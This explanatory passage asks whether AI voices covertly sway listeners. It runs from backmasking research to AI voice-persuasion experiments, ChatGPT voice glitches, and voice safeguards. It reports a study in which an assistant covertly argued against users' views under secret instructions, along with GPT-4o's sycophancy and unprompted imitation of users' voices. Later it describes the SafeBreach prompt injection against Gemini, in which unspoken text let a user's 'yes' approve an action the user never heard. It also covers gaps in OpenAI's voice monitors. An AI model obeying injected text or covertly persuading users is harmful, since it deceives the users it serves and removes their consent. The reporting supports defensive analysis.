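These tasks all required a deliberate judgement, but the preachers were claiming an effect on behaviour. Vokey and Read therefore used a spelling test. They first played reversed sentences such as "A saxophone is a reed instrument", then read out words for the students to spell, including some that could be spelled two ways, such as "read" or "reed". Earlier research had shown that hearing such a sentence forwards makes people more likely to choose the rarer spelling, even if they don't remember hearing the word. The reversed sentences had no effect. This is better evidence against the preachers'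 theory than the sorting tasks, because the students did not need to know that there was a message. The test measured only a small, immediate influence, but if reversed messages don't affect spelling, they are unlikely to change how people live.

### How expectation turns noise into words

Greenwald's audiences did hear phrases in the records he played. Vokey and Read wanted to know where the phrases came from, so they reversed readings of Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem *Jabberwocky* and the 23rd Psalm and listened for anything that resembled English. They found six phrases in each passage, including "I saw Satan" and "Saw a girl with a weasel in her mouth".

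They then asked the students to listen for particular phrases. Half the phrases came from the passage that was playing and half from the other one. The students' answers matched the researchers' assignment of phrases to passages 84.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People therefore hear a suggested phrase only if it fits the sound.

Suggestion led many students to report hearing a phrase they had not noticed before. They had already listened to the *Jabberwocky* recording several times while trying to hear other phrases. When the researchers surprised them with a new phrase that fitted the same recording, 83.1% said they heard it. Of those, 81.5% said they had not heard it on any earlier playing.

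Ordinary listening also combines sound with expectation, which is how people follow a conversation in a noisy room. One way to describe this is with Bayes' rule:

P(phrase | sound) ∝ P(sound | phrase) × P(phrase)

The left side is the probability that someone said a particular phrase, given the sound that reached the listener. It depends on how well the sound fits the phrase and how much the listener expected that phrase. Clear speech fits one phrase far better than any other, so expectation makes little difference. Reversed speech keeps some of the rhythm and stress of speech but fits many phrases about equally badly, so a suggestion can decide which one the listener hears. In Vokey's example, "Jesus loves you" in reverse sounds something like "we smell sausage", particularly to someone who has just read that phrase. The phrases from the wrong passage usually failed because the sound hardly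 fitted them.

Greenwald told his audiences what they were about to hear before he played each record. A caption on a clip of strange chatbot noises could prime listeners in the same way. Solotaroff knew what to listen for when the court played the Judas Priest song in a studio. He heard only an extra beat in the first chorus, but by the end of the second he could make out "do it". Two band members admitted to him that they had also heard it a couple of times. None of them could say whether they would have heard it without knowing about the lawsuit. A fairer test would ask people who had never heard of the case to write down any words they noticed.

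### From a found phrase to an intended one

Nickloff was searching the album for evidence, and a long search tends to turn up something by chance. Suppose a recording contains 300 short stretches that someone could isolate and replay, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of resembling a sinister phrase. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Moore would expect a search through dozens of amplified snippets from a three-minute heavy metal song to turn up a few words.

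Halford demonstrated this in court with a tape of phrases he had found in a morning of playing *Stained Class* backwards, including "Hey look, Ma, my chair's broken". Stars and Stripes (1990) reported that Whitehead accepted the role of suggestion but noted that the families' backward phrases, unlike Halford's, matched the themes of the songs, which he considered "an unlikely coincidence". But people who search a gloomy album for gloomy messages will tend to keep the phrases that fit and ignore the rest, so the match would be good evidence only if the searchers had listed every phrase they could make out.

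Musicians sometimes hide backward messages in their songs. An engineer who had worked on the Judas Priest song testified that he had also worked on a Pink Floyd track with a reversed message congratulating the listener on finding it. Vokey says such messages are unambiguous when played backwards, unlike accidental ones. "Do it" is short enough to arise by chance. Moore notes that the phrase was not on any single track of the 24-track master tape, where one might expect to find an added voice. Nickloff suggested that someone had spread it across 11 tracks, but he could not prove this from the CD. When CBS sent him the original master, he declined to examine it because its coating was flaking and he did not want to be responsible for it.

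Even proof that a band had hidden a message would not show that it affected anyone. Vokey and Read found this distinction very hard to explain to reporters, who mostly wanted to know whether the records contained satanic messages. One newspaper reported in a headline that professors had found none, but they had never looked for any. An Arkansas newspaper ran a front-page story on the research around the time that a bill requiring warning labels on records with backward messages was awaiting the governor's signature. The bill went back to the state senate, which defeated it. Vokey and Read suspect that the senators had misunderstood the research in the same way as the reporters had.

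## Experiments on how AI voices sway listeners

AI voices could influence listeners without their noticing through speech they hear plainly, unlike the tapes and the Judas Priest album, which supposedly held words that listeners could not make out. To test for this influence, researchers have to separate the effect of a voice from the effect of what it says.

Separating the effect of a voice from the effect of wording is difficult with human speakers, because people who sound different also tend to phrase things differently. Dolan (2026) reports in *Researchers used AI phone calls* that even trained actors struggle to suppress such habits in a live conversation. Software can deliver the same argument in any voice.

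Ethan Busby, a political scientist at Brigham Young University, and colleagues there and at Purdue University used this advantage in an experiment published in PNAS in 2026. They recruited about 4,300 US adults in May and June 2025 and asked them about government spending on national defence and on aid to the poor. For each issue, participants said whether the spending does more harm or good, whether it should rise or fall, and whether it strengthens democracy. The researchers combined the three answers into one score. They then randomly assigned each person to discuss one of the issues by phone with an AI agent whose voice sounded male or female.

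The Russian newspaper Век reports in *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026) that the calls lasted two or three minutes and used 14 synthetic voices with different accents. The system was a cascade in which GPT-4o wrote the replies. The agent asked for the person's opinion and then gave several arguments for the opposite view. Participants knew in advance that they would be talking to an AI, although the agent did not mention it during the call.

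On average, people's views moved towards the position the agent argued for, by about the same amount whether its voice sounded male or female. If half the participants heard each kind of voice, a sample this large would usually be enough to detect a gap of a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread), so any overall difference is probably small. The topic mattered more than the voice, as people changed their minds more about defence than about aid to the poor. Women also moved more than men, but the researchers could not assign sex at random, so another difference between the groups may explain this.

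### How the phone experiment separates voice from words

GPT-4o received the same prompt in every call and processed only text, so the choice of voice could not directly change its arguments. The voice could still change them indirectly if, for example, someone answered a male-sounding caller more curtly and GPT-4o then responded to that curter reply. The comparison between the two groups includes any such indirect effects, which is reasonable because they too would result from the voice.

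The researchers expected that the fit between voice and topic might matter. According to role congruity theory, people associate some subjects with men, such as defence, and others with women, such as care for the poor, and take a speaker less seriously on the "wrong" subject. The team's own summary, *The Sound of Persuasion*, reports "important penalties" for female-sounding voices that took positions at odds with these stereotypes, and none for male-sounding ones. Век describes the same penalty as small and as the result of an exploratory subgroup analysis. The more cautious description seems right, since searching many subgroups, like searching the Judas Priest album, can turn up something by chance.

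The finding also covers only the gender of a voice. Each of the 14 voices had its own pace, accent and warmth, and averaging them into a male group and a female group would hide an unusually persuasive voice in either. The comparison also doesn't show whether speech persuades people more than text, since everyone took a phone call. The outcome was a set of survey answers, which are only indirect evidence of how people would vote.

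The result is still some evidence against the common intuition that deeper voices are more persuasive. Dolan cites a pair of experiments from 2015 in which voters tended to prefer candidates with lower voices, which they associated with strength and competence. Voters could have that preference even if a deep voice gives no advantage in argument. A voter choosing between two strangers may have little besides their voices to go on, whereas a caller who gives reasons offers the listener much more to judge.

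### Experiments that found an effect of voice

Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva (2024), in *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making*, found that voice quality affected choices between meals. They used an older synthetic voice, built by joining recorded fragments of speech, and two more natural-sounding neural voices. In a listening test, 50 people rated the neural voices easier to understand, more enjoyable and better suited to suggesting food.

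Another 101 people then chose the more appealing meal from each of four pairs. For 28 people, the older voice described both meals. For the other 73, the older voice described one meal in each pair and a neural voice described the other. The researchers varied which meal got which voice, so a preference for particular dishes could not explain the result. People tended to choose the meal that the neural voice described (p = .033). The researchers call the effect small to medium (Cramér's V = 0.27, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one).

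The test appears to have counted everyone twice, comparing how often each person chose the neural voice with how often they chose the other one, as if the figures came from 146 people instead of 73. The second number adds no information, because someone who picks the neural voice three times out of four must have picked the other voice once. Counting each person once gives a p-value of about .07 and leaves the effect size unchanged. The finding is suggestive, and the experiment needs to be repeated with more people.

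Even if the preference is real, people may have chosen the meal whose description was easier to follow or remember. The older voice was flat and slow, at about 100 words a minute, while the neural voices spoke at 150 and 180. Dubiel and colleagues consider this explanation but doubt that anyone failed to understand a voice that companies have used widely for years. They could not identify which vocal quality was responsible for the preference, because the two neural voices did equally well.

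Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, report much larger effects with Mandarin speech. They tested five styles of a synthetic female voice, including authoritative, friendly and urgent, on 36 people in shopping and question-answering tasks. An authoritative voice increased how often people chose the target option from 22.7% to 77.3% in question-answering and from 2.9% to 61.7% in shopping.

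The paper reports the shopping result as an increase of 2,027.6%, which is so large mainly because the starting rate was only 2.9%. The increase was 59 percentage points, compared with 55 in question-answering, so the two effects were about the same size. With 36 participants, the starting rate probably represents very few choices, and one or two more would have cut the percentage increase sharply.

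Still, a shift of more than 50 points is unlikely to be noise, and it has a plausible explanation. Knowledgeable people often sound confident, so listeners have some reason to treat a confident tone as evidence that an answer is right. Synthetic speech breaks this connection because a designer can give true and false answers the same tone. The question-answering task involved false information, and listeners with no other way to check an answer may have relied on the tone. The effect would presumably be smaller for questions they knew something about. Zhang and colleagues also found that exaggerated urgency could provoke resistance.

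An accidental difference in emphasis could matter more when the user is giving consent. In *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation*, Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues (2025) studied requests for permission to use personal data, which voice assistants increasingly read aloud instead of showing on a screen. They ran two studies, of 343 and 594 people, and preregistered their plans for both before collecting the data. People accepted spoken requests less often than written ones. The researchers think spoken requests are harder to process.

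The researchers also changed how fast the voice said the words "Accept" and "Decline". This shifted decisions towards acceptance, but the effect was less controllable than they had predicted. A company could not rely on this technique to produce a particular answer, but it could unintentionally raise its acceptance rate if its speech software happened to stress one of the words. The result does not establish whether people noticed the change of pace.

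The University of Cincinnati's *UC research* describes work published in 2026 by Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher there, who found that speakers in two settings outside the laboratory did better when they sounded more like their audience. Hyun measured timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices of the same pitch and loudness. She analysed more than 7,000 pitches from the television programme *Shark Tank*, in which entrepreneurs ask investors for money, and compared the speakers' voices with those of the investors who backed them. She also analysed more than 2,000 campaigns on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, comparing the speakers' voices with the average voice of the people each campaign was aimed at.

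These outcomes involve real money, unlike choices between imaginary meals, but nobody assigned the voices at random. An entrepreneur who sounds like an investor may also share the investor's sex, region or type of schooling, and the investor may be responding to any of these. The university puts the Kickstarter advantage at hundreds of dollars per contributor, which is surprisingly large and makes such explanations more likely. Hyun's four experiments with advertisements deal with this problem better. Participants trusted familiar or similar voices more, although the experiments measured trust through ratings, not purchases.

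The university presents the research as a warning about voice cloning. But a scammer who clones a relative's voice relies on impersonation, which works differently because the victim believes the relative is calling. Hyun's finding would matter more for an assistant that gradually came to sound like its user, who might find the voice pleasant without thinking about why.

All of these studies gave the voice more opportunity to influence people than the phone experiment did. Dubiel and colleagues let people compare a clear voice with a clumsy one, side by side, for a choice that had no consequences for them. The Mandarin study used vocal styles that its designers had chosen to be manipulative. In the phone experiment, each person heard a single voice argue about a subject on which they already had an opinion. The results are compatible if vocal style mainly affects people who have little else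 to base a decision on.

### Speech compared with text and with human speakers

When OpenAI tested GPT-4o in 2024, its testers worried that false claims might be more persuasive in speech, especially if the model spoke with emotion. The company therefore ran a persuasion experiment with more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not close. Participants either listened to a recorded clip or had a conversation, and the speaker was either GPT-4o or a human. OpenAI measured how much this changed which party they said they would support.

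| | Effect of GPT-4o compared with a human | GPT-4o's effect one week later |
|---|---|---|
| **Recorded clip** | 78% as large | −0.72% |
| **Conversation** | 65% as large | 0.8% |

After a week, both effects were close to zero. Participants heard clips supporting the other side only after completing the follow-up survey, so this debriefing cannot explain why the effects faded. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk of GPT-4o's voice as low and that of its text as marginally medium. These ratings don't show that text was more persuasive than speech, because the text tests used articles and chatbots on various political topics and measured something else.

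The comparison with human speakers is now out of date. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in which newer systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. In one experiment, AI was nearly three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

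Those conversations took place in writing, and the result may not carry over fully to speech. Hackenburg and colleagues trace the AI's advantage to the amount of information it can deliver quickly. When they limited the AI to human speed and human-length messages, coached experts could match it. A voice has a similar limit, because it can deliver facts only as fast as a person can listen, while a screen can show several paragraphs at once. If the quantity of information is what persuades people, an AI that speaks may well be less persuasive than the same AI in a chat window.

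Earlier research on speech and text has had mixed results. Leschanowsky and colleagues cite a customer-service study in which voice took more effort, made people think more critically and was less persuasive. They also cite a study in which people who heard about a new technology liked it better than those who read about it.

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) shows that spoken conversation can shift opinions even if nobody tells the model to persuade. The researchers had people in Britain spend about ten minutes talking aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. They assigned the model one position, the other, or none. A control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI. The final sample had 616 people.

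Both instructed versions moved people towards their assigned positions, and the pro-feminist version moved them further. The version with no assigned position also moved people in the pro-feminist direction, which the researchers attribute to tendencies the model acquired in training. Testing this version is closer to everyday use than most persuasion experiments, because a user who asks an assistant to talk something over does not expect it to have a side.

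The researchers also tested whether flattery explained the changes of opinion. The model was almost always sycophantic, softening its disagreement and avoiding real challenges to the user. But its sycophancy was not associated with how far people's opinions moved, and seemed to affect only how they experienced the conversation. A pleasant manner could therefore make a biased conversation feel harmless without making it more persuasive. This analysis used transcripts, so it covered flattering words but not a flattering tone of voice. The experiment also had no group that typed, so it cannot show what the voice contributed.

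### Covert and open argument by a chatbot

All the experiments so far brought people to a conversation or a choice that the researchers had arranged. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot slips arguments into ordinary use. They built their own assistant and gave registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota four weeks to get used to using it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next eight weeks.

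In one group, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only in passing and only when the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant. At the end, people in one of those two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about the policy.

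People could type to the assistant, dictate, have its replies read aloud or switch to a hands-free spoken mode. The main results combine all these uses, so they are evidence about covert persuasion by chatbots in general and do not isolate the effect of voice.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated one of their questions, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot proposal. On that measure, the covert arguments shifted support by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 95% confidence interval for the covert figure runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on such a vote could easily be zero.

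The covert arguments had a weak effect largely because they were rare, so the result doesn't show that people resist an argument better when they don't know that someone is making it. After five weeks, the assistant had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to influence. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics for everyone, and the share rose to 60%. People still averaged only two or three conversations in which the policy came up.

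If the covert arguments had no effect on people who never encountered them, the average effect on those who did was

0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

This is still far below 0.36, but a passing remark is much less than a whole conversation about a policy. The covert effect also had more time to fade, because some of the remarks were weeks old by the final survey, whereas researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately after it ended.

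Velez and colleagues ran another test that helps to separate secrecy from exposure. During the first four weeks, they paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For some, it had instructions to present social media favourably, and for others to give a balanced account. This is how the three results compare:

| | Change in attitude, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Covert remarks about basic income over eight weeks | 0.034 |
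| Slanted conversation about social media | 0.168 |
| The same, three weeks later | 0.101 |
| Open argument about basic income | 0.36 |

The slanted conversation had about five times the effect of the covert remarks. The topics and questions differed, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it suggests that persuasion can work even when it is secret. Someone who controlled an assistant would have trouble getting people to talk about the chosen subject often enough. That difficulty would largely disappear if users raised it themselves, as they do when they ask which product to buy or what a ballot measure means.

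More than half of the effect on views of social media also remained after three weeks, whereas the effects of GPT-4o's voice had nearly vanished after one week. The experiments differ in too many ways to show that speech caused this difference. People may hold on to a new opinion about social media more easily than they change parties.

Survey answers can also differ from behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested whether AI can change behaviour, using real UK petitions. An AI model spent about seven minutes trying to persuade each participant to sign one, then the researchers asked whether they wanted to sign. The conversations had sizable effects on signing. AI can therefore change people's behaviour as well as their stated opinions, but there is no comparable result for the tone or timbre of a synthetic voice.

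### Why people fail to report the influence

*Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how seldom people credit an AI for their decisions. Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, published the experiment in October 2026. Fifty people with experience in statistical analysis used Claude Code, a text-based agent, to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand or end an advisory programme. For each of the five decisions they had to make, the researchers flipped a coin to decide which option Claude would favour, and did not tell the participants.

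The coin flips play the same part as the random voices in the phone experiment. Since they had nothing to do with the data, people who ignored Claude would have agreed with it about 50% of the time. They agreed with it 86% of the time. Suppose that Claude's advice settled a share f of the decisions, and that the rest matched it by luck half the time. Then

f + (1 − f)/2 = 0.86, so f = 0.72

Under this simple model, Claude's advice determined nearly three-quarters of the decisions. People who had leaned against its advice changed their minds in 60% of cases.

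Afterwards, 77% of the participants explained their decisions with Claude's reasoning, sometimes word for word. Only 15% mentioned Claude as an influence. Six guessed that the study was about AI's influence on decisions, and none suspected that a coin was involved.

The figures don't establish Wright's conclusion that participants passed off Claude's analysis as their own "apparently completely unconsciously". A person who finds an argument convincing will naturally cite the argument, not its source, when asked for reasons. Others may have known that they had followed Claude and preferred not to say so, particularly as experts whose judgement was supposedly being tested. The study does establish that people's own accounts are a poor guide to how much an AI influenced them. The participants were also not farmers, and people who ran a real cooperative might have deferred less.

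The participants could see Claude's recommendations, and could have examined the reasons for them and rejected them. A tone of voice contains no reasons to examine, so a listener influenced by it has none to repeat afterwards and will probably attribute the choice to something else.

The meal experiment tried to measure whether participants knew the voice had influenced them. Afterwards, they rated how much each of seven factors had affected their choices, including ingredients, novelty and the way the assistant presented the options. Presentation came last, with an average of 2.95 out of 5. But its score was reliably lower than those of only three of the other six factors, and a score near the middle of the scale does not show that participants denied being influenced by it. People who had heard the neural voices also gave presentation more weight than those who had heard only the older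 one (p = .017), so some of them may have noticed that the voices mattered. Dubiel and colleagues accept that they cannot show that people were unaware of the influence, and that the wording of the question may have confused some participants.

Zhang and colleagues say that their Mandarin voices often worked without people consciously detecting the manipulation. Detecting manipulation requires more than noticing how a voice sounds, though. A listener might notice that a voice sounds authoritative, and even like it for that reason, without suspecting that someone designed it to affect a purchase.

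Asking people whether a voice influenced them has a more basic problem. To know whether a voice changed your choice of meal, you would have to know what you would have chosen if another voice had described it, and nobody can observe that. The researchers can see the effect only by comparing groups. A participant who says the voice made no difference may be guessing, and for most people in the meal experiment that guess could well have been correct, because the effect was modest and many would have chosen the same meal anyway. Even a wrong answer is weak evidence of hidden influence, since people often misjudge the causes of their decisions, with or without AI.

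Telling people that they are dealing with an AI does not seem to protect them from its influence. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* tested AI-written arguments about policies, which moved readers by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Among readers who saw a label naming AI as the author, 94.6% believed it. Yet their support for the policies rose only about 1 point less than that of readers who believed a human was the author, a difference that could be due to chance. The participants in the phone experiment and the experts who used Claude also knew they were dealing with an AI, and changed their views anyway. A label would have given the experts no new information, but learning that a coin flip had determined the advice would have given them a reason to ignore it.

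## Sounds without text and text without sound

Each reply from a voice assistant has two versions, the sound the user hears and the text in the app. The two usually match, but ChatGPT users have heard noises, strange voices and an apparent advertisement that nobody had asked for. Security researchers found the opposite problem in Gemini, Google's assistant, which could act on text it had not read aloud.

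### ChatGPT's unexplained sounds

In 2024 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice. It published a clip in which the model bursts out "No!" and then continues its sentence in a voice like the tester's. Some cases followed very short, often inaudible user messages, which people tend to produce when they cough or use the hands-free mode in a noisy car.

OpenAI did not explain why such messages might have this effect, but the way the model generates speech suggests a reason. GPT-4o is autoregressive, which means that it produces each slice of sound on the basis of everything that came before. If s₁ to sₙ are successive slices, then

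p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The earlier slices include the user's speech as well as the model's own. After a cough or a near-silent turn in a real conversation, the same person often carries on speaking, so a model trained on conversations might continue in the user's voice. A few slices in the wrong voice would then make more of them likely.

The same feedback could explain a clip that spread on Reddit in April 2025. Disotto's *ChatGPT started speaking like a demon mid-conversation* describes a user who asked ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode about download speeds. The reply began in the preset Sol voice and became increasingly demonic. DailyAI's *ChatGPT Starts Speaking Like a Demon* (2025) adds that static built up before the voice broke into shrieks, and that other users had heard whistles, distorted laughter and changes of voice every few paragraphs. A small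 distortion early in a reply becomes part of what the model continues from, so it could grow. But a fault in the software that compresses or streams the audio might sound much the same, and we can't tell from the clip which it was.

In June 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's voice mode for subscribers and listed its known problems. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's voice is now more natural* reports that these included unexpected changes in pitch and volume, and "hallucinations" (random noises, background music and snippets resembling ads). OpenAI called the hallucinations rare and said it was investigating them. One user had recently reported that ChatGPT played an advertisement in the middle of a conversation, although OpenAI did not run ads at the time.

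"Hallucination" is more of a label than an explanation. OpenAI had used the word for factual errors in the GPT-4o system card, and a burst of music isn't a factual claim. The company also had an obvious interest in assuring people that it was not secretly advertising to them. But it had warned of stray sound effects and unexpected voices in the card ten months earlier, so it did not invent the problem to explain away an embarrassing clip.

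Google's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card* reports similar faults. It warns that the voices in Google's live translation system may shift after long pauses or change gender, and that in one setting background noise may introduce artefacts into the translated speech. OpenAI's account of voice imitation also mentions background noise. Noise can apparently disturb the output of both companies' systems, which is a reason to suspect a technical cause.

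### What a planted advertisement would look like

If OpenAI, an advertiser or an intruder had planted messages in ChatGPT's speech, the strange sounds should follow a different pattern from the one faults would produce.

| | Faults in the system | Planted messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Repetition** | Varied noises, or one noise wherever the same bug occurs | The same message in many conversations |
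| **Targeting** | Depends on background noise, pauses, the chosen voice or the app version | Depends on who the listener is |
| **Content** | No product or opinion benefits consistently | The same product or opinion keeps benefiting |
| **A test for outsiders** | Change the noise or the voice and see whether the sounds change | Ask the same questions from accounts with different owners and compare the sounds |

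Repetition is weak evidence by itself, because a bug can produce the same sound repeatedly. For example, some software generates sound in fixed-length blocks. If it fills the unused end of the last block with values that don't represent silence, every reply will end with the same whoosh.

Words can also recur without anyone planting them. In *Issues with voice input via microphone on Android*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, someone complained that "Thanks for watching and dont forget to subscribe" kept appearing in a conversation about a book. Many online videos end this way, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on audio and video, so a stock phrase from such recordings could appear for many users. Although the line sounds promotional, it would be useless to an advertiser because it doesn't name a channel.

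Advertisements can also seem targeted when they aren't. The model generates sounds that fit the conversation, so a stray advertisement during a chat about cooking is more likely to be for food than for cars, even if nobody intended the model to advertise. Advertisements that matched something the user had never mentioned, such as their age or where they live, would be more suspicious.

The known cases fit the faults much better than they fit covert influence. The April reports have no message in common, and OpenAI's list from June mixes ads with noises and music, which would serve no advertiser. The advertisement is the most suspicious case, but one report cannot show that any product kept benefiting. These sounds are also poor candidates for covert influence because they were all easy to hear and listeners promptly complained about them online. However, people can only report what they notice,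 so the complaints provide no evidence about signals that nobody heard.

Even a very rare fault would produce a steady supply of alarming clips. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026), more than 150 million people a week speak to ChatGPT through features such as voice and dictation. If one in a million encountered a striking fault each week, at least 150 people would be affected. The eeriest recordings would spread furthest, and a caption may then lead listeners to hear words in the noise, as happened with supposed backward messages on rock albums.

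OpenAI has since started testing real advertisements, so its lack of ads in June 2025 no longer counts against suspicions about newer recordings. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* describes them as clearly labelled, separate from the chatbot's answers and limited to adults in the United States on free and cheaper plans. Anyone who now hears an unlabelled advertisement could check whether the product belongs to a current OpenAI advertiser. A match would deserve investigation, though a model trained on recordings full of commercials will sometimes name a real advertiser by accident.

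### Why records rarely settle the question

The user's own record of a voice conversation is normally a transcript. If ChatGPT answers a question and then shrieks, the transcript may show only an ordinary answer. Sometimes the transcript is missing too. OpenAI's *Degraded Performance in ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode* (2024) reports that for nearly three hours on 17 December 2024, some voice conversations did not appear in users' histories.

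OpenAI may keep better evidence than the app displays. In *Loss of Voice Chat History Degrades Product Value*, a post on the company's forum, Sam complained that voice sessions disappeared. Another user replied that a full backup from OpenAI had included audio files, but could not remember how to get one. The original audio would at least help locate a fault. If the file that OpenAI's servers sent contains the shriek, the problem arose before the sound reached the phone; otherwise, it arose in the phone or its connection.

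Finding out why the model made a sound is harder, and would probably require many attempts to reproduce it. If a fault affects one reply in 10,000, a journalist who tries 100 times has about a 1% chance of hearing it. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 30,000 replies. Disotto tried to reproduce the demonic voice and failed, but that failure is very weak evidence of how the clip came about.

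Outsiders can now run tests on that scale. GPT-Live-1 replaced Advanced Voice Mode as ChatGPT's default voice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API* announced that developers could use the model in their own software, so they can generate and search thousands of replies automatically. The results would apply to that model, not to the one people heard in April 2025. They might not apply to ChatGPT's current voice either, since OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* show that GPT-Live-1.1 arrived in October 2026.

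It has also become easier to check where a clip came from. Since the end of July 2026, supported GPT-Live audio has carried a watermark, a faint signal that software can use to identify the audio's origin, and OpenAI offers a public tool for detecting it. A positive result would tie the speech to OpenAI's system, but it would not explain an odd noise in the clip or rule out that somebody added the noise later.

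### What the companies checked

OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o were badly suited to finding stray sounds. The company converted questions from its existing written safety tests into synthetic speech, played them to the model and scored only the text of each answer, except where it needed to assess the voice. Its moderation software also worked from transcripts of what the user and the model said.

This was a sensible way to look for dangerous instructions or abuse, which are mostly a matter of words, but it was poorly suited to finding problems with sound. OpenAI acknowledged that synthetic questions might not reproduce the background noise, overlapping voices and varied intonation of real use, and that these could change the model's behaviour. The tests therefore largely left out the noisy, broken-off turns that sometimes preceded voice imitation. One version of the system card rates 93% of spoken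 answers as safe on these tests and another rates 100%, but a strange sound, such as a scream at the end of an answer, would not have affected either score.

A separate program checked the voice during the conversation and stopped the output if the speaker did not match the chosen preset voice. In OpenAI's internal tests it had a recall of 1.0, so it caught every meaningful change of speaker. Its precision in English was 0.96, so about 4% of its alarms were false. The test clips included other preset voices, human voices and cases where the model had copied a voice from the prompt. These are all changes of speaker, so the results do not show that the program would react to static, music or a door slamming.

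The distorted Sol voice reached the user despite this check. The program may still have recognised the voice as Sol or reacted too late, or the distortion may have arisen after the check. OpenAI also had filters to block music, which it built to protect copyright, and restrictions on violent and erotic speech, which it said it had not designed to cover screams, moans or gunshots. An advertisement read calmly in the Sol voice could have passed all these safeguards, because the speaker would match, there would be no music, and the moderation software checks for harmful language, not unwanted advertising.

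More than 100 outside testers also tried to make GPT-4o misbehave. Their fields of expertise included steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside other material, but OpenAI's list of the risks they tested does not include hidden messages.

For GPT-Live, OpenAI used more realistic test questions. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes one set based on recordings from users who had agreed to share them, and another that used synthetic speech for difficult or rare cases. On the first set, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 for handling illicit behaviour, compared with 0.74 for Advanced Voice Mode. The other categories, such as self-harm, personal data and emotional reliance, also concern the topic of conversation, and none covers stray sounds or unrequested voices. OpenAI calls some of the new evaluations "audio-native" but does not say whether the graders listened to the replies or read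 them.

There is some sign of progress on preventing imitation. Testers examined impersonation and disturbed audio with the surrounding safeguards switched off, and found that the model still followed OpenAI's policy on voice cloning. The card does not report how often the model imitated a user's voice unprompted, as happened in 2024. OpenAI also checks GPT-Live's output during a call and can interrupt it, but does not specify whether it checks the sound or only the words.

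Some of Google's published tests have a similar limit. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Model Evaluation* describes a travel-booking test in which the company turned written requests into speech but kept the original scoring method, which assesses whether the model calls the right booking functions in the right order. A model that made the right calls would get full marks even if it also produced unrelated sounds.

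Transcripts may become worse evidence of influence as voice models improve. GPT-Live can listen and speak at the same time, and it says "mhmm" or "yeah" while the user is talking. Much of the meaning of these sounds depends on timing and tone. An encouraging "mhmm" and a doubtful one look identical in writing, but a user might well respond to them differently.

### The Gemini read-aloud flaw

The Gemini case involved unspoken text rather than strange sounds. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* reports that researchers at the security company SafeBreach found an outsider could send a message containing instructions for the assistant. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an AI system follows text from a third party as though it came from the user. When the user asked Gemini to read out their messages, it could process part of the text without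 speaking it.

Gemini normally needed the user's approval before taking a sensitive action. But as TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* explains, the user could hear a harmless question, answer "yes", and approve a different action they had not heard. In SafeBreach's demonstrations, the assistant started a Zoom call and controlled smart-home devices. The risk was greatest for people driving or otherwise not looking at the screen. SecurityWeek mentions no attacks on real users.

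This evidence is much stronger than anything behind the ChatGPT suspicions. SafeBreach identified the sender, the signal and the effect, and Google changed its product in response. But the signal was in the text. A recording of the conversation would have contained an ordinary question and answer, and even careful acoustic analysis would have found nothing wrong. An investigator would have needed the text that Gemini processed and a log of what it did next.

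The user sincerely answered "yes" to the question they heard, but the assistant applied that answer to a different question. The attack worked by keeping the user out of the decision, not by persuading them, so it would be misleading to cite the case as proof that AI voices can influence people subliminally.

SafeBreach told Google about the problem in August 2025. Google fixed it in mid-November by improving the classifiers that screen content for the assistant, and SafeBreach published its findings in June 2026. The fix stopped the reported attack, but more fixes may be needed. Google had already added protections after SafeBreach showed that calendar invitations could carry instructions to Gemini, and the new method got around them. SafeBreach argues that companies should stop patching individual routes of attack and reconsider how assistants decide what to trust. One way would be to let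 a spoken "yes" authorise only the action the assistant has just described aloud, whatever other text it has received.

The question of what a spoken answer authorises now extends beyond Gemini. GPT-Live passes harder tasks to another model, which works in the background while the voice model keeps talking, and since September 2026 users have been able to operate connected apps through it. Nobody has shown that GPT-Live shares Gemini's flaw. But someone using it with their phone in a pocket hears only the voice model's account of the work, and would have to look at the screen to check whether that account matches what was done.

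## Hidden commands to speech recognisers

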